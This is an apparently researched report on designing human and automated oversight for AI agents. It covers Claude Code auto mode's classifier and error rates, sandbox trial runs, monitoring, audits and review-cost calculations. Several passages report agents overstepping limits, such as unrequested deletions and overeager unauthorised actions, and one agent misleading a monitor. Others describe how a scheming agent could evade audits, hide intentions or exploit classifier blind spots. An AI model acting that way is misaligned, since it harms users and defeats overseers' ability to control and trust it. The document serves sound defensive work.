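Human approval suits rare actions that could do great harm and are hard to reverse, as long as the work can wait and the reviewer can tell a good action from a bad one. It tires reviewers, and it fails when the request leaves out what they need to judge the action.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the usual command, which follows instructions stored in a separate file. Depending on the project, the command may delete only temporary files or also delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, therefore suggests that agents preview which files an action will change and confirm the goal before starting,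 as well as asking about individual actions along the way.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan over taste, so the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. It does suggest that reviewers will think more if a deployer asks them about the plan rather than each step. But a plan can't cover what the agent does when the plan fails. At PocketOS, the agent improvised the deletion in response to a login problem, which a plan is unlikely to have mentioned.

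Approving a whole project once is even weaker. The German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said compliance units usually got involved only when a project started, used new data or gained a feature. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents produce too many events for separate units to handle in this way. They propose that the departments using the agents supervise them continuously, with some central oversight for work such as testing and occasional audits.

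### Auto mode: checking by type of action

Automated approval uses software in place of the human reviewer. It suits actions that are too frequent for people to check and only occasionally dangerous. A fixed rule is enough when the condition is exact, such as requiring that a refund be no larger than the original payment. Other decisions need an AI model to interpret what the user wanted.

Claude Code's auto mode combines the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, so the company looked for a middle way between constant prompts and none. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

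1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed in narrow terms.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including commands, web access and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action.

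The tiers depend on what an action can affect and whether someone can undo it, not on whether the work is routine. An agent can write a new kind of program inside the project without any check, but a routine deletion elsewhere goes to the classifier. A deployer who followed contingency theory alone would have done nearly the opposite.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This is meant to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, as happened when Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled a monitor. But if the agent cancels a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

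When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an overeager agent tried to do something the user had not authorised.

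Suppose a deployer's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With these error rates, auto mode would block about 8 of the dangerous actions (10 × 0.83) and miss about 2. It would also block about 40 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.004), so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes matter less than they would if every block interrupted someone, because usually the agent only has to try another way.

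The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first checks each action and errs towards blocking, which is why Anthropic accepts the misses. A second, more careful stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The table applies both sets of error rates to the same 10,000 actions.

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 9 | About 1 | About 850 |
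| Both stages | About 8 | About 2 | About 40 |

Adding the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and avoids blocking about 810 harmless ones. Where a single missed dangerous action could destroy a business, it might be better to use the fast filter alone and have a person review what it blocks.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between one and three of the ten dangerous actions. They were not quite random, since an employee or a later review had to notice each one, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody spotted. The number of misses also depends on how many actions are dangerous. If 100 in 10,000 were dangerous instead of 10, the same classifier would miss about 17.

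In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

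The classifier did much worse in an outside test of vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that stated a clear aim but left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the agents' changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the requests were much harder than normal work. But the result reveals a weakness in the second tier, because an edit is easy to undo only until another program acts on the edited file.

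Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode and published more favourable figures. In the test where people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The second comparison is less convincing because users choose their own mode. Those who approve commands by hand may do so because they are working on live systems, where serious harm is more likely.

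The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Such limits may also leave fewer actions to review. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7, and the agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those. Only 3 actions stopped to wait for a person.

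Trębacz and colleagues warn that, under the same design, an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing.

### Trying an action out before approving it

A checker can make better decisions if it sees what an action does. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records the effects and gives an AI model a short report of them. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command, and otherwise restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

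Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Caper replaced auto mode's check, with the same AI models for the agent and the checker, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The report also reduced false alarms. In a separate test, a checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it saw only the conversation and the command, but only 1.0% when it also had the report.

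One case resembles the coffee-machine firm's database work. A user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the checker blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

Undoing harm afterwards worked less well. In a rival system, the agent saw a summary of changes after each command and decided whether to reverse them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. In another set of tests, this system did slightly worse than no approval at all, partly because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it.

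Trial runs suit actions that a deployer can reproduce safely and whose effects software can measure. They can't reveal effects outside the copied system, and a malicious program might behave well until it reaches the real one. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in this way. A trial run also wouldn't help with a doubtful refund request, because it would show that the payment works but not whether the customer is lying.

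### Watching the work and stopping it

Monitoring suits work where harm builds slowly and produces a sign that somebody can recognise in time. For example, if the refund agent misread a clause, total payouts might rise over several hours, so a supervisor could notice and pause the agent. The main difficulty is choosing what to watch.

Passi and Singh argue that monitoring should show people what they can act on, not everything the agent does. In the fruit-fly laboratory, one task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The project's lead researcher could quickly check the work with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

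The plot would not catch every mistake. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. An agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong frame, while the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. A deployer who relies on one signal therefore needs another check for the errors that signal misses.

It is also hard to monitor many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined a week of Codex use in June. About two thirds of users in organisations never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. But in one group of users, nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point. Someone with five agents can watch each for only a fifth of the time, and may miss a problem that lasts a few minutes.

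If the harm comes too fast for anyone to react, the deployer can sometimes delay it. The coffee-machine firm could hold approved refunds until the end of the day, which would give a supervisor hours to stop a payment that nobody could otherwise stop, though customers would wait slightly longer. The delay that PocketOS's hosting provider normally put on deletions served a similar purpose.

### Letting the agent ask for help

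An agent can also stop and ask a person. This suits tasks with many exceptions, when somebody else has the missing information and the work can wait for an answer. It takes less of people's time than having them approve every action, but it works only if the agent notices that it needs help.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential details that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated colleague about them. On the database tasks, four leading models from early 2026 solved between 86% and 91% when they had all the details, and between 5% and 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

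These scores make the questions look worse than they were, because an agent had to close every gap to pass. If an agent found each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four in 41% of tasks. Even so, the best model on the database tasks asked about 61% of the gaps, and nearly half its questions were irrelevant. Newer models may do better, since Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and its results improved on both kinds of task.

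Anthropic found that, in real use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Deployers should therefore treat these questions mainly as help with the task, not as a safety check.

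Agents also compete for the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the timing of their questions as a single problem, in which the best moment for one agent to ask depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. It mentions that if staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust when its customer-service agents pass cases to staff. This makes sense for questions that only improve the service, but it would be dangerous for risky actions, because the agents would do more without help on the days when staff were least able to notice a mistake.

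An agent won't ask about a case that looks familiar, such as the trade-fair invoice, so an audit of its work has to include the cases it didn't ask about.

### Auditing afterwards

Auditing suits work that is frequent, easy to correct and easy to judge once finished. It doesn't delay the agent, and the auditor can look at many cases together, which makes a repeated mistake easier to see. But it comes too late to prevent permanent damage, and an audit of results alone can miss a bad method, such as the fruit-fly shortcut.

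Passi and Singh note that the details needed for an audit are often scattered across plans, tool records and the agent's memory, and that even a full log may not show why the agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because it may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. This is another reason for the firm's bookkeeper to choose headings without seeing the agent's.

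Deployers also have to arrange the audit before they need it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if they will have access to relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment. They also recommend deciding in advance what counts as an incident, and including unacceptable methods as well as security breaches, so that a shortcut doesn't count as a success just because it happened to give the right answer.

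### How people oversee agents in practice

Anthropic's usage study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's model made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

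Users also oversaw Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often too, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

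The pattern looks like a good fit under contingency theory, since people give the agent more freedom on complex work. The rise in interruptions also suggests that experienced users are still paying attention. But complexity is different from uncertainty and danger. A complex compiler may be harmless if it exists only on the programmer's computer, while a one-line edit to a live payment system could be disastrous.

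Anthropic suspects that impracticality could explain these figures. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. Its product also started new users on manual approval, so part of the change with experience may just reflect people discovering the settings.

The interruptions are also hard to interpret. About a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt, so some of the increase comes from users switching away from that method. And without knowing how many mistakes users failed to interrupt, we can't tell whether 9% was too low.

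This is evidence of what Van de Ven and Drazin call selection. It shows which oversight people choose for which work, but not whether the choice improves results. Anthropic reports that between August and December its employees' success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the product was improving during those months, so the agent may have needed less help. The usage figures are therefore better evidence that step-by-step approval is impractical on long tasks than that people have matched oversight to the task.

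By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. A high rate of automatic approval is now weaker evidence of users' judgement, because it is the default.

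Better evidence of fit comes from people who adjust their oversight to the action. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his own code but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three add a human check where a mistake would affect others or be hard to undo. Anthropic used these cases to promote its product and gives no error rates, so they show a sensible practice but not its effect.

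### Oversight for the firm's three tasks

The coffee-machine firm can now combine the forms. The table gives an arrangement for each task, leaving aside how many cases people should review.

| Task | Before the action | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | The agent can only read invoices and enter headings | The agent can mark an invoice as unclear and leave it for a bookkeeper | A bookkeeper audits a sample, including invoices the agent did not mark |
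| Paying or declining refunds | Software enforces the $200 limit and checks the order; an employee decides doubtful and larger claims | The firm holds payments until evening, and a supervisor can stop them if the total looks wrong | An employee audits refusals and payments against customers' original messages |
| Changing the live database | The agent works on an isolated copy; an engineer approves the tested commands and their effects | Software runs only the approved commands and stops at the first error | Engineers check the orders and the other systems that use the data |

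Invoices get the least checking beforehand because mistakes are easy to judge and correct afterwards. The firm would learn little from approving each one, since courier bills look much alike.

Refunds need a mixture of audits and prior review. An audit is enough for most refusals, since the firm can still pay later. An employee should review doubtful payments before the firm makes them, and the firm shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise them. Software can flag claims that are late or come from a customer who has already claimed twice this year. An unclear photograph is harder to detect automatically, which is one reason to audit payments that passed every check.

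For database changes, the engineer has to approve the exact commands that ran on the copy, and the agent has to run only those commands on the live system. Otherwise, the agent could make changes that the engineer never approved. The live data may have changed since the test, so the firm should repeat the test if much time has passed, and take a fresh backup before running the commands. The copy doesn't include the finance team's Friday spreadsheet, so when a change affects the table behind it, the engineer should warn the finance team beforehand and ask them to check the next spreadsheet.

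## Deciding how much human review a task needs

The coffee-machine firm has decided where people should check each task, but not how many actions they should check. A simple calculation can show when a review is worth its cost. The numbers below are invented, and a real firm would have to replace them with its own.

### A threshold for review

Reviewing an action before it takes effect is worthwhile on average if

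p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, L is the loss the error would cause, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and stops it, and c is the cost of the review, including delay. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour. A two-minute invoice check then costs $1, and a refund check costs $2 if it takes four minutes rather than the six assumed earlier. An engineer's review of a database change costs $60, including the wait.

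| Task | p | L | d | Loss prevented per review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an invoice | 2% | $20 | 0.8 | $0.32 | $1 |
| Paying a refund | 2% | $300 | 0.7 | $4.20 | $2 |
| Changing the live database | 0.5% | $200,000 | 0.5 | $500 | $60 |

Under this rule, the firm should review every refund and database change but not every invoice. Invoices are the easiest to check, but too little money is at stake to justify reviewing them all. Database errors are the rarest and the hardest to catch, yet reviewing every change prevents losses worth more than eight times what the review costs. How routine a task is matters only through its effect on p, d and c, so routineness alone isn't enough to determine how much review the task needs.

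The rule also gives break-even points. Reviewing every invoice would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 6.25% of them wrong, and reviewing refunds is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least a third of the bad payments.

The rule leaves out the good actions that reviewers block by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly refused 2% of valid refunds, and each refusal cost the firm $50 in lost business, the average cost of a review would rise by about $1. Reviewing refunds would still save more than it cost, but by a smaller margin.

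### Reducing the loss instead

The $300 loss applies only if nothing limits the size of a refund. With the firm's $200 cap, a review prevents an average loss of at most $2.80, which is still more than the review costs. A $100 cap would reduce the maximum benefit to $1.40, so the firm could let small refunds through without review and have an employee decide the larger ones.

Backups also reduce the value of a review. If a fresh backup reduced the loss from a bad database change to $20,000, a review would prevent an average loss of only $50, slightly less than the review costs. But backups can fail, and at PocketOS they seemed to disappear along with the data. With a 10% chance of failure, the average loss from a bad change is $38,000, and a review prevents an average loss of $95. The engineers should therefore test the backup before relying on it to skip the review.

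### When reviewers stop paying attention

Suppose approval fatigue reduces d for refunds from 0.7 to 0.2. Each review then prevents $1.20 of losses and still costs $2. With 80 refunds a day, the firm spends $160 to prevent $96, whereas attentive reviewers would have prevented $336.

The change would barely show in the firm's records. If reviewers refuse only bad payments, their approval rate rises from 98.6% to 99.6%. A high approval rate, like the 93% that Anthropic reported for coding agents, can therefore come from either careful or careless review. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a deployer shouldn't treat it as a request for fewer checks.

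*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that people pay less attention as they review more of AI agents' work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

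The agents may have improved, though, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved only 42%, far from automatic approval. The study makes fatigue plausible but can't show how many more errors got through.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can measure d only if they know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained defects that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, so d was about 0.39. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

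Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of using agents did no better than those with less. Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

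A different experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested whether people notice when an agent exceeds its task. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that overreached.

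Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Most of their rules were to be asked each time. They saw only 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but still approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, so reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee closer attention. The groups were not fully randomised, and some approvals were probably deliberate. In the group asked about every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. The session was also too short to test fatigue over hundreds of requests.

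People miss errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. At the coffee-machine firm, one refund in fifty is bad, so its reviewers could face a similar problem.

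*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals, such as radiologists, showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. All this research concerns visual search, so the findings may not apply to reading a customer's claim.

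Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined how students classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. A majority vote increases the error rate when most voters are wrong. The firm would do better to hold a payment if any reviewer objects, though this would also delay more valid refunds.

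Planted errors are a more promising remedy. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained the letter and told participants afterwards where it was. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

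The firm could similarly add fake bad claims to the refund queue and use software to block their payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch. This would give the firm an estimate of d. The fakes would need to look like the frauds the firm receives, or the reviewers might learn to spot only the fakes. The paper also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer.

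### When the agent's answer influences the reviewer

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it instead of working out their own, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than the firm expects from its agent.

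People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. Physicians with access to unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the difference in average scores probably understates the harm that a wrong suggestion did.

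AI can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether court claims meet the requirements for a judgment when the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and took over 25% less time. In the firm's calculation, a tool like this would raise d and lower c. An assistant that shows the customer's photograph beside the order history is probably safer than one that recommends a decision, because the reviewer still has to decide.

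Noticing an error is only part of d, because somebody also has to stop or correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the US food-assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they fix 64% of detectable errors. An agent may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene, or continue despite attempts to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 60 of 695 cases as visible failures that nobody had a meaningful chance to stop. For these, d is close to zero however attentive the reviewer is.

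### Choosing which actions to review

The firm can review only some of the 80 refunds. Suppose software flags 20 a day for reasons such as a late claim or a repeat customer, and these include three quarters of the bad ones. The chance of an error is then 6% among flagged refunds and about 0.67% among the rest. With d at 0.7, reviewing a flagged refund prevents an average loss of $12.60 and reviewing one of the others prevents $1.40, so only the flagged refunds are worth the $2 cost of a review.

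| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive review of every refund | 80 | $336 | $160 | $176 |
| Tired review of every refund | 80 | $96 | $160 | −$64 |
| Attentive review of flagged refunds | 20 | $252 | $40 | $212 |

Reviewers may also be less likely to miss bad claims in a shorter queue that contains more of them, though Yan's results are a reason not to assume this.

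The advantage of reviewing only flagged actions depends on how well the flags separate good actions from bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A deployer therefore can't use average accuracy alone to work out how much review an agent needs.

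### How long to spend on each review

Oversight intensity also includes how closely people look. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, but a firm that saves money by hurrying its reviewers may also lower d.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this trade-off. In one example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes costs 600 minutes of work later. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes, and checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is

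5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 4 minutes at an error rate of 2% and about 16 minutes at 20%. The time rises slowly because each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal something new. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets the same 0.85% of errors through in both cases. A better agent saves the reviewer time, but the finished work gets no better until the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%.

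Trusting an agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the error rate is high enough for checking to be worthwhile either way, a reviewer who thinks it is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after fixing the missed errors. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers. When the reviewers were given an error rate one-tenth of the true one, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This supports the prediction about excessive trust, but it isn't direct evidence about people. The exact formula also holds only if the chance of finding an error the reviewer hasn't yet found stays the same from minute to minute.

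### Green's critique of human oversight

Requiring a person to check an AI agent's work may do little good if reviewers miss many errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and argued that people are unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

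The experiments only partly support the first objection. Reviewers often miss at least half the errors, but they rarely miss all of them, and weak review can be worthwhile when the stakes are high. An engineer who caught only one in fifteen bad database changes would still prevent about $67 in losses for each $60 review.

The second objection, that review can make a risk seem acceptable, is harder to answer. When the engineer catches half the bad changes, each review prevents an average loss of $500, but another $500 remains. If the firm gives the agent access to the live database only because an engineer will check its work, it would not have taken on that remaining risk without the review. The firm therefore has to decide separately whether the agent should have access at all.

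Most replies to Green accept that human oversight often fails but argue that better conditions can make it work. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, because oversight can't deal with every risk. Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to share responsibility for making oversight possible, and warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

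Salgado-Criado questions whether the overseer has to be human. He proposes comparing people and software on speed, reliability, cost and precision, then using whichever does better, or both if neither is better on all four.

These replies are reasonable, and the court-claims experiment shows that better tools can improve human review. But the replies describe what good oversight needs without showing how often organisations provide it. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies, and the coffee-machine firm would need to measure d before relying on it.

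### How many cases to audit

An audit of a small random sample prevents little harm directly, because most mistakes fall outside the sample. It is useful mainly for estimating p, the share of cases the agent gets wrong. The chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the audit finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. For 300 clean cases the bound is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

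| Invoices audited, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | $20 |
| 300 | About 1% | $300 |
| 2,000 | About 0.15% | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 |

The right sample size depends on the decision. Reviewing every invoice pays only if the error rate is above 6.25%, so the firm needs to know whether its rate is higher than that. At the assumed rate of 2%, an audit of 300 invoices would find about six errors and put the upper bound on the error rate at about 4%, low enough for the firm to keep letting invoices through. Auditing 2,000 would give a more precise estimate but lead to the same decision, while 20 would be too few to decide.

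The bound assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, 300 apparently clean invoices support an upper bound of 1.25% on the error rate, not 1%. The sample must also be random. The firm can audit extra invoices from suppliers that have caused problems, but it should count them separately.

Auditing can't establish that rare actions are safe. If the agent makes three database changes a week, the firm would need almost two years to collect 300 and nearly two centuries to collect 30,000. The firm can learn faster by having the agent attempt many changes on copies of the database, but those tests may leave out what makes the live system dangerous.

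### Where the calculation breaks down

For database changes, the harmful error rate, p, is largely a guess. After a year of about 150 changes with no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. Review is worthwhile at any rate above 0.06%, and the firm would need about 5,000 changes without a harmful error to show that the rate was lower. It should therefore keep reviewing them, especially since trusting an agent too much usually costs more than reviewing it too much.

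Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a firm could not survive. Suppose a database change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss that would bankrupt the company. A review that catches half of such errors prevents an average loss of $10, so the rule would reject a review that costs $60, but the owners may reasonably disagree. They should decide which losses are unacceptable and block the actions that could cause them, because the review would still miss half of the errors. L should also include harm to customers, even if the firm would never have to pay for it.

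The rule treats each error as separate, but an agent can repeat one misreading across many cases. If a misread clause would lead to fifty bad refunds, a reviewer who catches it in the first refund could save the firm $15,000 instead of $300. Checking the other forty-nine would then add little. The rule can therefore undervalue reviewing a few refunds of each kind and overvalue reviewing all of them.

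Deliberate misbehaviour is the most serious problem for the calculation, because p and d then depend on the oversight. An agent trying to avoid detection could behave well whenever it expected an audit, save harmful actions for times when reviewers were busy, and present those actions persuasively. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Three hundred clean invoices would be weak evidence about such an agent's next action. If the firm can't rule out such behaviour, it should set the agent's permissions by the worst damage they allow and assume that the reviewer may miss a harmful action.

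## Checking that the oversight fits and changing it over time

The coffee-machine firm chose its controls using estimates of how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them reviewers catch. Those estimates may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The firm can check them with planted errors, the share of rejections that turn out to be right, harm found afterwards, the time it takes to notice a mistake, and reviewers' workload. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own.

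### Planted errors and rejected actions

If an employee catches 14 of 20 fake bad claims planted in the refund queue, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few fakes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The firm should also plant some unusual but valid claims, because the bad ones can't show whether reviewers are too strict.

A good result on artificial test cases may only mean that the cases were easy. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7% of them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets contained different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap doesn't show how much easier the artificial cases were. Still, a deployer who had run only the artificial test would have expected about a third of the miss rate found on the real actions.

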